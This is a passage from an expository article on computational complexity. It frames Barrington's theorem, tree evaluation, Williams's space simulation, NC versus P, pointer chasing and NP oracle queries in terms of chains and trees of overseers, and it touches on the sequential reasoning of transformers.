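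"Not" needs no extra overseers either. The last overseer in a block also applies the reverse of the block's cycle, whatever the facts are. A yes then leaves the number unchanged, and a no changes it. "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false, so an OR gate is an AND gate with its inputs and output negated.

Each level of gates therefore multiplies the length of the chain by four. At depth 10, the chain has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 steps. The tree it replaces has 1,024 facts at the bottom and checks each once, while the chain checks each 1,024 times.

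This method squares the length of the chain. The three-digit game has three levels of choices, so it needs 64 overseers, compared with eight when the notes could hold several verdicts. In the forty-move game, each overseer passes on one of five values instead of up to forty verdicts, but the chain grows from about 1.1 trillion overseers to about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

This growth is manageable for shallow trees. A circuit of depth proportional to log n can find whether most of n inputs are "yes", and 4 raised to a multiple of log n is only polynomial in n. The chimpanzee can therefore do this count with instructions of polynomial length.

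### Why five values?

The method needs two cycles whose commutator remains useful at every level, however deep the tree goes. With only three or four values, this eventually fails. If we take commutators of rearrangements of four things, then commutators of those, and so on, after a few rounds only the rearrangement that leaves everything in place remains, and we can no longer distinguish yes from no. Mathematicians call a group of rearrangements solvable if repeatedly taking commutators reduces it to that single rearrangement. The full group of rearrangements of five things is not solvable.

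Barrington proved that, under a strict rule for reading off the answer, a chain that makes only reversible changes to three values needs about 2ⁿ steps to check that n facts are all true. The argument that every solvable group is too weak is less secure because it depends on a conjecture that shallow circuits cannot find a majority even if they can count remainders.

A similar pattern appears when two people, Alice and Bob, each know half of the input. In *Overlays and Limited Memory Communication*, Papakonstantinou, Scheder and Song studied protocols in which Alice sends Bob a series of short messages. Bob forgets each message before the next arrives, except for what he can record in a small number of memory states.

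Bob can find out whose number is larger even with no memory. Alice sends her digits from the left, and Bob stops at the first one that differs from his own. If her number is 7,312 and his is 7,284, he stops at her 3, which is larger than his 2, so her number is larger. He doesn't need to remember the 7, because he would have stopped there if his first digit were different.

With no memory states, Alice and Bob can solve exactly the problems in the communication version of Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. With three states, they can solve problems at every fixed level of the communication version of the polynomial hierarchy. With five, they can solve exactly the problems in the communication version of PSPACE, and a larger fixed number of states adds nothing. A little lasting memory therefore makes a large difference, provided there are enough rounds.

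### Three bits are enough for PSPACE

Jin-Yi Cai and Merrick Furst applied the idea to much deeper trees. They proved that a long line of simple tasks can solve every problem in PSPACE. Each task receives the original input, its own number in the line and at most three bits from the task before it. Barrington's method needs three bits because it uses five values, and two bits can represent only four.

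Theorists call a class "serialisable" if its problems split up in this way. *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes* (2009) defines the line so that the number of stages is 2 to the power of a polynomial in n, and every stage runs the same program. In Cai and Furst's version, each stage takes polynomial time. Later work showed that even AC⁰ circuits, which have polynomial size and the same fixed depth for every input length, can do each stage's job.

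A task's job can be worked out from its number. For example, the tree for the formula "there is an a such that for every b, a equals b" has two levels of gates, so the chain has 16 tasks, numbered from 00 to 33 in base 4. The first digit gives the value of a, which is true for 0 and 2 and false for 1 and 3. The second digit gives the value of b in the same way. Task 21 checks whether a equals b when a is true and b is false. They differ, so the task passes on the number it received, leaving aside any adjustment for "or". The digits also determine which cycle a task applies, where 0 and 1 stand for making a change and 2 and 3 for undoing it.

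A formula with n variables needs 4ⁿ tasks, and each task's number has n digits. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into such formulas, so lines of tasks like this one can handle all of PSPACE.

Vollmer's *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory* outlines a proof in which each task passes on a permutation of five numbers. There are 120 such permutations, so specifying one takes seven bits. Tracking where a single number ends up takes only three bits.

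Exponentially long chains that pass ordinary text also reach exactly PSPACE, so limiting the findings to three bits doesn't reduce the set of problems a chain can supervise, but it does make the chain much longer. For a computer with 100 bits of memory, Hubinger's chain may need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ overseers. The halving tree for the same computer is about 10,000 levels deep, so the three-bit chain has around 4¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tasks, a number with roughly 6,000 digits.

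Writing down a task's place in such a line takes about 20,000 bits, far more than the 100 bits that the chain no longer passes on. Cai and Furst's tasks are given their numbers, but if overseers had to tell each other their place, the messages would be longer than before. The benefit is that overseers have to trust earlier overseers for only three bits, because a clock can supply the place number.

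The order of the tasks is essential. If overseers 2 and 3 in the AND example trade places, both checks of A come before both checks of B. Each change is then undone immediately, and the number always ends at 1. Known upper bounds suggest that simple tasks that must give the right answer in any order may not reach even fairly low levels of the polynomial hierarchy. But if the tasks can make random choices, and acceptance depends on an exact count of the outcomes, passing one bit between tasks is enough for the entire hierarchy. Such tasks solve exactly the problems in NPᴾᴾ, where the algorithm that checks a short proof can also look up whether most of an enormous set of cases have some property.

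The rules for changing the passed value matter too. Vollmer describes results by Hertrampf and colleagues on reading a very long string of answers with a fixed set of rules. If the rules contain a group that is not solvable, they reach all of PSPACE. If every group in them is solvable, they reach only the polynomial hierarchy extended with counting remainders. If the rules never cycle, they reach only the polynomial hierarchy. No one has proved that these classes are different.

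### Remembering one answer while working out another

Overseers often need to exchange more than a yes or a no. Theorists study this case using the tree evaluation problem, where the goal is to find the value at the top of a tree of height h. Each leaf holds a value of b bits. Every other node has d children and a table that gives its own b-bit value for each combination of its children's values.

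How much a chain must pass on depends on how much memory one computer needs to evaluate the tree. If a computer can do this with s bits of memory, a chain can run that computer one step at a time, with messages of about s bits. Those bits include a record of how far the computer has got. Cai and Furst's tasks also received such a record, but it didn't count toward the size of their messages.

The obvious approach is to evaluate the children one at a time and write down each value. While the computer works on one child, it has to keep the values of the siblings it has already evaluated, and the same is true at every level below, so this takes about h·d·b bits. Barrington's method uses no less memory if we count the step number. Looking up a value in a table with d·b input bits takes about d·b levels of two-input gates, so the full circuit has a depth of about h·d·b, and a step number in the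 resulting chain would be about 2·h·d·b bits long.

Stephen Cook and colleagues introduced the tree evaluation problem in 2012 because they expected it to need a lot of memory. They hoped to use it to prove that some problems in P cannot be solved in logarithmic memory. Their central conjecture depended partly on the natural assumption that remembering one answer while computing another takes the memory for the computation plus the memory for the answer. Mertz (2022), in *The Complexity of Composition*, refuted the conjecture with the first improved algorithms for the problem, some of them joint work with James Cook.

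These algorithms use memory that is already full. Suppose a computer has to multiply two unknown answers, x and y, but its notepad holds the numbers 7 and 4, which it must not lose. It can add x and y to those numbers and subtract them later. The table shows this for x = 2 and y = 3.

| Step | Notepad | Change to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7, 4 | add 7 × 4 | 28 |
| Add x | 9, 4 | subtract 9 × 4 | −8 |
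| Add y | 9, 7 | add 9 × 7 | 55 |
| Subtract x | 7, 7 | subtract 7 × 7 | 6 |
| Subtract y | 7, 4 | none | 6 |

The total is 2 × 3, and the notepad again holds 7 and 4. The method works for any numbers on the notepad, because everything except x × y cancels. As with Barrington's four overseers, the computer works out x twice and y twice, once to add each answer and once to remove it. If x and y come from further multiplications, the computer can work them out the same way without clearing any space first.

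Cook and Mertz's 2024 algorithm extends this idea from multiplication to arbitrary tables. All levels of the tree share one notepad of about d·b bits, and each level needs about log(d·b) more bits to record its progress. The total is about h·log(d·b) + d·b bits.

For a tree with height 1,000, two children per node and 1,000-bit values, the obvious method needs about 2 million bits. Cook and Mertz's method needs about 1,000 × 11 + 2,000, or 13,000 bits, ignoring constant factors. A chain that imitates their method can pass on about 150 times fewer bits, but the chain is longer because the method computes each child's value many times, while the obvious method visits each child only once. Each level of the tree multiplies the number of steps by a factor that grows with d·b.

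### Turning a long computation into a tree

In 2025, Ryan Williams used this algorithm to save memory on computations that don't look like trees. He proved that a Turing machine with several tapes that runs for t steps can be simulated in about √(t log t) bits of memory. The best earlier method, by Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant, was 50 years old and needed about t/log t bits. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the older method needs about 25 billion bits and Williams's needs about 6.3 million, which is less than a megabyte.

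The proof first cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. During one block, each of the machine's heads can move at most b cells, so the machine can read and change only a small part of each tape. We can describe everything that happened in the block using about b bits. To work out a block, we need the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the contents of the tape near each head, which come from the last block that visited that part of the tape. Each block therefore depends on only a few earlier ones, which in turn depend on a few others, back to the start.

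This is a tree evaluation problem with a height of about t/b, b-bit values and a fixed number of children per node. The same block may appear in the tree a huge number of times, but the computer never writes out the whole tree.

Cook and Mertz's algorithm can evaluate this tree in about (t/b)·log b + b bits. The obvious method saves nothing, since it stores b bits at each of t/b levels, or t bits in total. Longer blocks make the tree shorter but the notepad larger. The two terms balance when b is about √(t log t), which gives Williams's bound.

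The simulation again takes an enormous number of steps, exponential in roughly the square root of t. Simulating a trillion-step computation directly takes about a trillion steps, while a simulation with 6.3 million bits of memory can take up to a number of steps with about 1.9 million digits before it has to repeat itself. Nobody could run a chain that long, but the theorem shows that overseers can work with much shorter notes than the computation seems to need.

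As Aaronson (2025) notes in *Ryan Williams strikes again*, the result also implies that some problems solvable in memory proportional to n require nearly n² steps on a Turing machine with several tapes. If they could be solved much faster, Williams's simulation would solve them in less memory than they provably need. A chain that solves such a problem must therefore take nearly n² steps in total, even though its notes can be short.

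Aaronson adds that a version of the theorem that could be applied repeatedly would prove that P differs from PSPACE, and therefore that branching helps at polynomial depth. If repetition could reduce the memory needed for every problem in P to at most n² bits, PSPACE would have to be larger than P, because n³ bits of memory can solve problems that n² bits cannot. But Williams's simulation takes exponential time, so we can't simply apply it again to its own result.

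### When one answer serves several overseers

In a circuit, one gate can send its result to many others, which avoids work that overseers in different branches of a tree may repeat. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, proved that a computer can evaluate any circuit with s gates using about √(s log s) bits of memory. The earlier bound, about √s·(log s)^1.5, came from combining Williams's theorem with the best known way to run circuits on Turing machines. For a trillion gates, the new bound is about 6.3 million bits instead of 250 million, again ignoring constant factors.

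Shalunov's method orders the gates so that each comes after its inputs, then cuts the list into blocks of b gates. A circuit with s gates gives s/b blocks, so no path through the blocks can be longer than s/b, however deep the original circuit was. Each block passes on the values of its b gates.

The gates in one block may take inputs from as many as 2b different blocks, so evaluating the tree directly would need a large notepad. Even the best choice of b gives a bound of about s to the power of two-thirds, or 100 million bits for a trillion gates. Shalunov therefore adds relay blocks, which do no computing but run alongside the circuit and gradually collect the values that a particular block will need. With these relays, every block reads from at most two others.

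The relays are like overseers who only copy messages. They add to the number of blocks but not to the length of the longest path. Shalunov checked the central lemma about them in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. In the version for the 2026 Computational Complexity Conference, Shalunov also shows that an algorithm for tree evaluation in logarithmic memory would bring the bound down to √s.

### A language model's window as a message

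Large language models also work through long problems with limited notes. They are built on transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model can read only the most recent tokens, up to the length of its context window. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, we can think of each new token as the work of one overseer in a chain. That overseer reads the window, adds one token and passes the window on without its oldest token.

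Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved how much such a chain can do. A fixed transformer with a window of s tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s, as long as the window can hold the whole input and the reasoning can be any length. Longer inputs change only the window length and the formula that encodes how far back each token is, not the number of parameters or their precision. With a window polynomial in the input length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

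One half of the proof is simple. A computer can store the last s tokens, calculate the next one, delete the oldest and repeat, so it never needs much more memory than the window.

For the other half, Li and Wang use a Post machine, which stores its data in a queue. At each step it removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back, much as a context window loses its oldest token and gains a new one. The queue holds the contents of a Turing machine's tape as if the tape's ends were joined. When the Turing machine's head moves right, the Post machine updates the current symbol if needed and moves it from the front to the back. When the head moves left, the Post machine has to cycle through nearly the entire queue to reach the previous symbol.

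Because of these rotations, a computation of t steps in memory s takes up to about t·s reasoning tokens. For 10 million steps and a window of 100,000 tokens, that is about a trillion tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reduces the slowdown per step from s to sᶜ, for any fixed c above zero, if the model has enough precision and large enough internal vectors. With c = 0.1, the same example takes around 32 million tokens, ignoring constant factors. Each token also takes a fixed amount of time to produce, instead of requiring the model to look back over everything it has written.

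Earlier constructions needed a window that grew with the running time, or a model that grew with the input. Li and Wang's construction needs neither, but they chose the transformer's parameters by hand to make it imitate a machine. They also used a simplified form of attention, in which the model attends only to the highest-scoring tokens. The theorem therefore describes what some transformer of this kind can do, but doesn't show that training would find it.

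The length of the reasoning is also a limit, separate from the size of the window. With polynomially many reasoning tokens, transformers stay within P, as does a polynomially deep chain of overseers. If P and PSPACE differ, solving the remaining problems in PSPACE takes longer reasoning. The faster simulation doesn't change this, because it reduces the work per step but not the number of steps t.

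## When does branching save time, and when must steps come in order?

Overseers who keep short notes need a longer chain, and each has to wait for another to finish. If 1,000 overseers work in a line and each takes an hour, the answer arrives after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of round-the-clock work. A balanced binary tree with ten levels contains 1,023 overseers. Those on the same level can work at once, so if each spends an hour combining the answers from below, the tree finishes in ten hours.

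The theory so far ignored waiting time and assumed that one overseer could solve any problem in P. To compare waiting times, we have to compare problems within P and give each overseer only a small fixed job, like a single gate in a circuit. The work is then the total number of jobs, and the depth is how long the answer takes when there are enough overseers to do every job as soon as it is ready.

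Usually there are too few people for that. Zadeh and Santucci (2017), in *Distributed Algorithms and Optimization*, give limits on how long p people take:

work / p ≤ time ≤ work / p + depth

Suppose 50 people staff the ten-level tree. The bottom level has 512 jobs and takes 11 hours, with only 12 people working in the last hour. The next three levels take 6, 3 and 2 hours, and the remaining six take an hour each, for a total of 28 hours. The formula gives a minimum of 20.5 hours and a maximum of 30.5. The maximum holds because each level has at most one hour in which some people are idle. Brent (1974) proved the original, slightly tighter bound in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*. It is depth + (work − depth)/p, which is 30.3 hours here. But 50 people would finish the chain of 1,000 no faster than one person would.

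The class NC contains the problems that many workers can solve quickly together. Stephen Cook named it "Nick's Class" after Nicholas Pippenger, who had studied such circuits. A problem is in NC if circuits with polynomially many gates can solve it in depth at most a fixed power of log n, where n is the input length in bits. For an input of a million bits, (log n)² is about 400. Every problem in NC is also in P, since one worker can do polynomially many small jobs alone.

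A delegation tree of depth 400 could need 2⁴⁰⁰ overseers if none of them shared answers the way gates in a circuit can. Fast delegation therefore often depends on reusing answers as well as on branching.

### Regrouping a chain that passes short messages

An overseer in a chain can start work before receiving the previous overseer's message if only a few messages are possible, because it can prepare a response to each one in advance.

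Suppose four overseers each check one chapter of a report and pass along a rating of green, amber or red. A chapter with a fault lowers the rating by one step. A chapter that corrects an earlier one turns amber back to green, but a red rating never improves. The table shows each chapter's outgoing rating for every possible incoming rating.

| Chapter | Green arrives | Amber arrives | Red arrives |
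|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fault) | amber | red | red |
| 2 (correction) | green | green | red |
| 3 (fault) | amber | red | red |
| 4 (fault) | amber | red | red |
| 1 and 2 together | green | red | red |
| 3 and 4 together | red | red | red |
| All four | red | red | red |

The four overseers can fill in their rows at the same time. One colleague then combines chapters 1 and 2 while another combines 3 and 4. For example, chapter 1 turns green into amber and chapter 2 turns amber into green, so together they turn green into green. A last colleague combines the two results and finds that the report, which started on green, has a final rating of red.

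Each row is a function from incoming messages to outgoing ones, and combining two rows means applying one function after the other. This operation is associative, so for three chapters in a fixed order, we get the same result whether we start by combining the first two or the last two. Zadeh and Santucci add up a list of n numbers in a tree of depth log n and note that the same analysis works for any associative operation.

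A chain of n overseers who pass one of k values can therefore finish in about log n rounds. For 1,000 overseers, that means one round to write the rows and ten to combine them. This takes more total work, because each overseer has to prepare for all k possible messages when only one will arrive.

The rows can also give every message along the way. In the first round, each overseer combines their own row with the row one place earlier. They then combine their result with the result from two places earlier, then four, then eight, doubling the distance each round. After ten rounds, each of the 1,000 overseers has a row that covers everything up to their own place. Theorists call this task parallel prefix, and Ladner and Fischer found a way to do it with fewer combinations.

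Lecture notes from UMass apply the idea to machines that read their input once with a fixed amount of memory, such as one that checks whether the number of 1s is even. Circuits of depth proportional to log n, where n is the input length, can solve any problem these machines can. Barrington's theorem shows that polynomially long chains can simulate any circuit of that depth, even when each step passes on only one of five values, so these chains and circuits solve exactly the same problems.

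Regrouping can work even when the number of possible messages is unlimited, if each overseer's function has a short description. Suppose one overseer doubles a number and adds 3, and the next triples the result and adds 1. We can work out, without knowing the original number, that together they multiply it by 6 and add 10.

Brent used this to evaluate arithmetic expressions. If X is a medium-sized part of an expression, the whole expression equals (AX + B)/(CX + D), where A, B, C and D don't depend on X. One group of processors can therefore find A, B, C and D while another finds X. With p processors, an expression of n numbers takes at most 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/p steps. For 1,000 numbers and 1,000 processors, that is about 50 steps, even if the brackets are nested hundreds deep.

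### Long messages and Savitch's midpoints

Overseers who exchange even a short paragraph could never write out the table, because each overseer's row needs 2ᵇ entries for a message of b bits. With 20 bits, that is about a million entries, and with 100 bits, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Savitch's midpoint method, which the PSPACE tree uses, needs no such tables. Suppose the possible messages are railway stations, and one overseer's step is a direct train from one station to another. To check whether someone can get from Leeds to Vienna on at most 1,024 trains, we try every station as the halfway point and check whether each half takes at most 512 trains. After ten halvings, each question is about one direct train, which we can look up in the timetable.

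A single worker who tries the midpoints one at a time needs very little memory, but might have to ask around 10³³ questions on a network of 1,000 stations.

Nearly all of those questions are repeats, since a million pairs of stations and 11 distances give only 11 million different ones. The circuit in the UMass notes has one gate for each question and answers all the questions about the same distance at once. This requires about ten rounds if a gate can take any number of inputs, or 110 if each gate takes two.

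A chain that passes b-bit messages has 2ᵇ stations. If b is proportional to log n, this number is polynomial in n, so every problem that one computer can solve in logarithmic memory is in NC.

For longer messages, the tree can be slower than the chain it replaces. With 100-bit messages, each halving takes about 101 levels of two-input gates, 100 to go through the possible midpoints and one to join the halves. A chain of 1,000 overseers needs ten halvings, or about 1,010 levels, which is slightly more than the chain's 1,000 steps. The method saves time on much longer chains, such as the 2¹⁰⁰-step run that the PSPACE tree handled, but the tree then needs an astronomical number of overseers.

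### Problems that appear to need their steps in order

Many problems in P have an obvious step-by-step method but no known parallel method that is much faster. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit on given inputs. One worker can evaluate the gates in order, computing each from the ones before it.

Every other problem in P translates into this one. In Hubinger's second proof, the symbol in one cell of a Turing machine's tape depends on a few facts about the previous step. A small cluster of gates can compute that symbol from those facts. A circuit with one cluster for each cell at each step therefore computes what the machine does. The clusters are all alike, so many workers can write the circuit down quickly in parallel.

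Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete. It is therefore in P, and if it or any other P-complete problem has a fast parallel method (that is, if it is in NC), then every problem in P has one and NC equals P.

The regrouping methods fail here. A layer of 100 gates has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of values, so its table would be far too large. Brent's method applies to expressions, which use each intermediate result only once, but a gate in a circuit can feed many others. If each of 100 gates uses the previous gate's result twice, writing the circuit as an expression takes about 2¹⁰⁰ symbols.

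Paterson and Valiant proved that any circuit with T gates has an equivalent circuit of depth about T/log T. For a million gates, this gives a depth of around 50,000, ignoring constant factors, but the new circuit may need exponentially many gates.

Similar-looking problems can differ in whether they are known to have fast parallel methods. Linear programming, which includes planning a factory's output within limits on labour and materials, is P-complete. Matching as many workers as possible to jobs they can do has a fast parallel method that uses random choices. P-completeness describes a problem's hardest cases, and some restricted kinds of linear programming are in NC.

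Theorists believe that NC is smaller than P but have not proved it. The UMass notes rank this as the second most important open question in complexity theory, after P versus NP. Theorists have proved that NC is smaller than PSPACE, so overseers in a polynomially deep tree can settle problems that no circuit with polynomially many gates and a depth of some power of log n can settle.

### Cases with a proof

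We can prove that steps must come in order if we count questions to an oracle instead of computation. Suppose overseers must ask an oracle a question, use its answer as the next question, and repeat this 1,000 times. The answers are 100-bit strings with no pattern.

Overseers almost always get only one step further per round, however many of them ask questions at once. To skip a step, one of them would have to guess the right question from 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. A team that asks a trillion questions over 999 rounds has less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of finding the 1,000th answer.

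This proof holds whether or not P equals NC, because the team gets unlimited computation between rounds. But it requires an unpredictable oracle with a vast number of possible questions. If there were only 1,000 questions, the team could ask them all in the first round and work out the rest alone. When the oracle stands for human judgement, the result applies only if each judgement determines the next question and nobody can guess the judgement beforehand.

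Pointer chasing gives another kind of proof, in which two people hold different halves of the information. Suppose every account at Alice's bank forwards its money to one account at Bob's bank, and every account at Bob's forwards its money to one at Alice's. Each bank has n accounts, and Alice and Bob can each see only their own bank's records. They want to find where money from a given account at Alice's bank ends up after k transfers.

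If they take turns naming the next account, they need k messages and about k log n bits. With a billion accounts at each bank and 100 transfers, that is about 3,000 bits. If they may send only 99 messages, one of them has to send information before knowing which account matters.

Nisan and Wigderson found a way to save one message. Alice and Bob randomly pick 10n/k accounts at each bank, here 100 million, and tell each other where those accounts forward their money. They then follow the trail as before. If the trail reaches one of these accounts, the person speaking can take two steps in one message. Each step has a one in ten chance of reaching one, so the chance that all 100 steps miss is about 1 in 40,000. But sharing the records takes about 6 billion bits.

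No method can avoid a large increase. In *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024) proved that with one message too few, Alice and Bob need on the order of n/k + k bits, even if they only have to say whether the last account's number is odd and may be wrong a third of the time. In the example, this is about 10 million bits, ignoring constant factors. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) contains a simple proof that with the same number of messages, but no errors or random choices allowed, they need at least n/8 bits for any k, or 125 million here.

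When the trail is long enough, having one fewer message adds little to the number of bits Alice and Bob must send. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) proves that they need on the order of k log(n/k) bits even if they can send as many messages as they like. Once k is larger than the square root of n, this is close to the number of bits Nisan and Wigderson's method uses, which is about (n/k + k) log n. For a trail of a million transfers between the same two banks, that formula gives 30.03 million bits, compared with 30 million for taking turns.

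Mao and colleagues conjectured that the factor of log n in this formula was unnecessary for long trails. Fischer and colleagues showed that it is necessary when k is a fixed power of n between the square root of n and n itself.

These bounds come from splitting up the records. If one team could see both banks' records, it could follow 100 transfers in about seven rounds by working out where two transfers lead from every account, then four, then eight, and so on, as in a parallel prefix computation. Overseers who each see different documents may therefore have to consult each other in sequence on a problem that would be highly parallel if they could pool what they know.

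### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many machine learning tasks resemble the circuit value problem. They hypothesize that AI systems need more sequential steps to get better at reasoning, decision making and predicting how things change over time, and that more parallel computation cannot replace those steps. They call a problem "inherently serial" if it lies outside TC, the class of problems that shallow circuits can solve when they have majority gates as well as ordinary ones. TC is the same class as NC, which allows only ordinary gates, because shallow circuits of ordinary gates can also count votes.

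On the website for the paper, Liu and colleagues use the example of balls bouncing in a box. A formula can give the position of a single ball after ten seconds. With five balls, each collision changes which collisions happen later, and there seems to be no way to find the hundredth collision without working through the first 99.

The theoretical part of the argument assumes that NC does not equal P, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is a belief, "not a theorem". Colliding balls can imitate the logic gates of a computer, and so can Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that changes according to eight rules. A fast parallel method for predicting either in general would therefore mean that NC equals P.

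They extend the claim to mathematics questions by comparing school word problems to an arithmetic version of the circuit value problem. This step is less convincing because the comparison works only for problems that reuse their intermediate results heavily. If a solution uses each intermediate result only once, it is an ordinary arithmetic expression, which Brent's method can evaluate in few rounds.

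Liu and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but collected results from other researchers:

- In a simulated task of controlling a humanoid body, a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096.
- On four mathematics benchmarks, models that wrote one long chain of reasoning scored higher than models that spent the same number of tokens on several short ones and took a majority vote.
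- In the board game Hex, programs played better when they searched more positions before each move.

The mathematics result is the most relevant to oversight because it holds total computation fixed. But in a majority vote, every copy of the model attempts the whole question instead of a part of it, so the result doesn't show how a delegation tree would do. The Hex result is weaker evidence because searching more positions also takes more total computation.

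Having many steps in a row does not guarantee serial computation either. Diffusion models generate images or text by removing noise over many steps, often hundreds. Liu and colleagues proved that if the model's network has a fixed depth, the model can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, however many steps it takes. The output is close to its final form after a limited number of steps, so later steps add almost nothing. The proof doesn't cover cases where the output becomes more complex as the problem grows, or where the network is badly trained.

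A language model's single pass over its input also has a fixed depth. Its written reasoning can exceed that depth because each new token depends on the tokens before it.

Liu and colleagues accept the objection that machine learning works by finding shortcuts, but reply that every task has only so many shortcuts and that the remaining steps must still come in order. They also point out that parallel methods may handle most cases that come up in practice, or give answers that are close enough. For example, predicting a room's temperature doesn't require following every molecule in it. An overseer who needs only a rough verdict may likewise avoid a long chain.

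### Following a trail with limited memory

Doubling the length of the known trail in each round requires access to all the records. *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need* (Wang, 2026) studies transformers that can't keep them all. A language model stores information about earlier tokens in a cache, and developers often discard part of it because it takes up so much memory. Wang's model has to follow k pointers through a list of n entries, and each layer can look at only s of those entries.

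With the whole list available, about log k layers are enough. Wang proved that a model with a smaller cache needs at least about k/s layers, because each layer can bring in at most s new entries. Wang also gave a method that uses about (k/s) × log 2s layers by doubling within one section of the trail at a time. Ignoring constant factors, these formulas give the following layer counts for a trail of 1,000 pointers in a model of ordinary width and precision.

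| Entries in the cache | Proved minimum | Wang's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 100 | 10 | 80 |

With one cache entry, the model can do no better than a chain. As the cache grows, it can work on more of the trail in parallel.

Narrow or low-precision models face a second limit, because one layer may not carry enough bits to identify an entry. Wang proved that the number of layers must be at least the larger of the two limits, and conjectured that for small caches the limits multiply. The second limit makes no difference in a typical large model. Such a model might have 32 attention heads, each handling 128 numbers of 16 bits, so a layer can carry about 65,000 bits, while identifying one of a million entries takes only 20.

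Which entries a cache keeps matters, as well as how many. Wang compared caches filled at random with caches that adapt to the trail, over the ten rounds of doubling needed for about 1,000 pointers. If a cache holds a tenth of a million-entry list, a random cache has at most about a 0.2% chance of containing what is needed in every round. The best adaptive cache has a 10% chance, however many rounds there are.

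## What if overseers may put only a few questions to a stronger system?

The overseers in a chain or tree all have the same modest ability and make up for it in numbers. An overseer might instead have a much stronger system that it can consult only a few times, for example because each answer is expensive.

Theorists model such a system as an NP oracle, so every "yes" has a short proof that the overseer could check. Suppose 30 nurses have asked for leave next month. The overseer could ask the oracle whether any rota fills every shift and gives at least 12 nurses their leave. The rota itself would prove a "yes", but a "no" has no such proof, so the overseer has to trust it.

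A polynomial-time overseer that can question an NP oracle as often as time allows can solve exactly the problems in Pᴺᴾ. If the number of questions may grow only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input, it can solve exactly the problems in Pᴺᴾ[log]. Papadimitriou and Zachos asked in 1982 which problems could be solved with so few questions.

Two problems about the rota show the difference. In the first, the overseer wants to know whether the largest number of nurses who can have their leave is even. There are 31 possible numbers, from 0 to 30, so binary search finds the right one in five questions. The overseer first asks whether at least 16 nurses can have leave, and each later question halves the remaining range.

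Now suppose the hospital grants leave by seniority, and the overseer wants to know whether the most junior nurse gets leave. The obvious method is to ask whether the most senior nurse can have leave, then whether the next can as well, and so on down the list. This takes 30 questions, each depending on all the earlier answers. Krentel proved that a logical version of this problem is among the hardest in Pᴺᴾ.

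*On polynomially many queries to NP or QMA oracles* (Gharibian and Rudolph, 2021) describes a similar pair of problems. Deciding whether a given number divides the length of the shortest tour of a set of cities is among the hardest problems in Pᴺᴾ. Deciding whether it divides the size of the largest group of people who all know each other is only as hard as Pᴺᴾ[log]. The group's size can't exceed the total number of people, so binary search finds it with few queries, while a tour's length can have many digits and take many more.

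Pᴺᴾ lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and so within PSPACE. A polynomially deep delegation tree can therefore solve every problem that an overseer with an NP oracle can, though it may need exponentially many overseers.

### Asking every possible follow-up at once

An overseer can base adaptive questions on earlier answers, but must write all parallel questions before seeing any answers. The overseer can always replace k adaptive questions with 2ᵏ − 1 parallel ones.

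For example, an overseer with two adaptive questions asks the first and then one of two possible follow-ups. It could instead ask all three questions together and ignore the follow-up that the first answer makes irrelevant. To find both follow-ups, it works through its instructions twice, once as if the first answer were "yes" and once as if it were "no".

Three adaptive yes-or-no questions can be replaced by 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 parallel ones, and ten by 1,023. This works for any oracle, including a person. In general, k adaptive questions become 2^k − 1 parallel ones, which is exponential in k but only polynomial in n if k is proportional to log n.

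### Counting the yeses

An overseer with an NP oracle can also replace many parallel questions with a few adaptive ones. Suppose the overseer has 1,000 questions and a rule that turns the answers into a verdict. The overseer first finds out how many of the answers are "yes", without asking each question.

An NP oracle can answer "Is the answer 'yes' to at least 500 of these questions?" as a single question, because proofs of 500 "yes" answers together prove it. There are 1,001 possible totals of "yes" answers, so binary search finds the right one in ten questions.

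Suppose the total is 437. The overseer then asks whether there are proofs for 437 of these questions such that its rule approves when those 437 count as "yes" and the rest as "no". Only 437 of the questions have proofs, so the proofs must cover exactly the questions whose answer is "yes". The overseer gets the correct verdict after 11 questions.

This method is called the census argument. Buss and Hay (1987), in *On Truth-Table Reducibility to SAT and the Difference Hierarchy over NP*, and Hemachandra independently proved that polynomially many parallel questions to an NP oracle are equivalent to logarithmically many adaptive ones. The census argument shows that adaptive questions can replace parallel ones, since the binary search takes about c log n steps for nᶜ questions. Conversely, parallel questions can replace adaptive ones if all the possible follow-ups are written out in advance.

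The census reduces the number of questions the overseer has to ask, but not the amount of checking. To check a "yes" to the question about 500 proofs, the overseer still has to read all 500.

The argument also works when the questions come in several rounds. *Computational Complexity of Strong and Average Justified Representation* (Ai and Tao, 2026) studies an example from committee elections. Suppose 150 voters are filling three seats, and each may approve any number of candidates. If 50 voters all approve the same candidate, a fair committee must include at least one member each of them approves, though not necessarily the same one. If 100 voters have two approved candidates in common, each of them must approve at least two members, and so on. Sometimes no committee meets all these requirements, and the overseer has to find out whether one does.

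In the first round, the overseer asks whether each voter belongs to a group that deserves one, two or three committee members, which takes 450 questions. The answers show what each voter must get. In the second round, the overseer asks whether any committee gives every voter what they must get.

With a census, the overseer needs ten questions for this instead of 451. It uses nine to find the number of yeses in the first round. In the last, it asks for that many proofs of group membership and a committee that gives those voters what they deserve.

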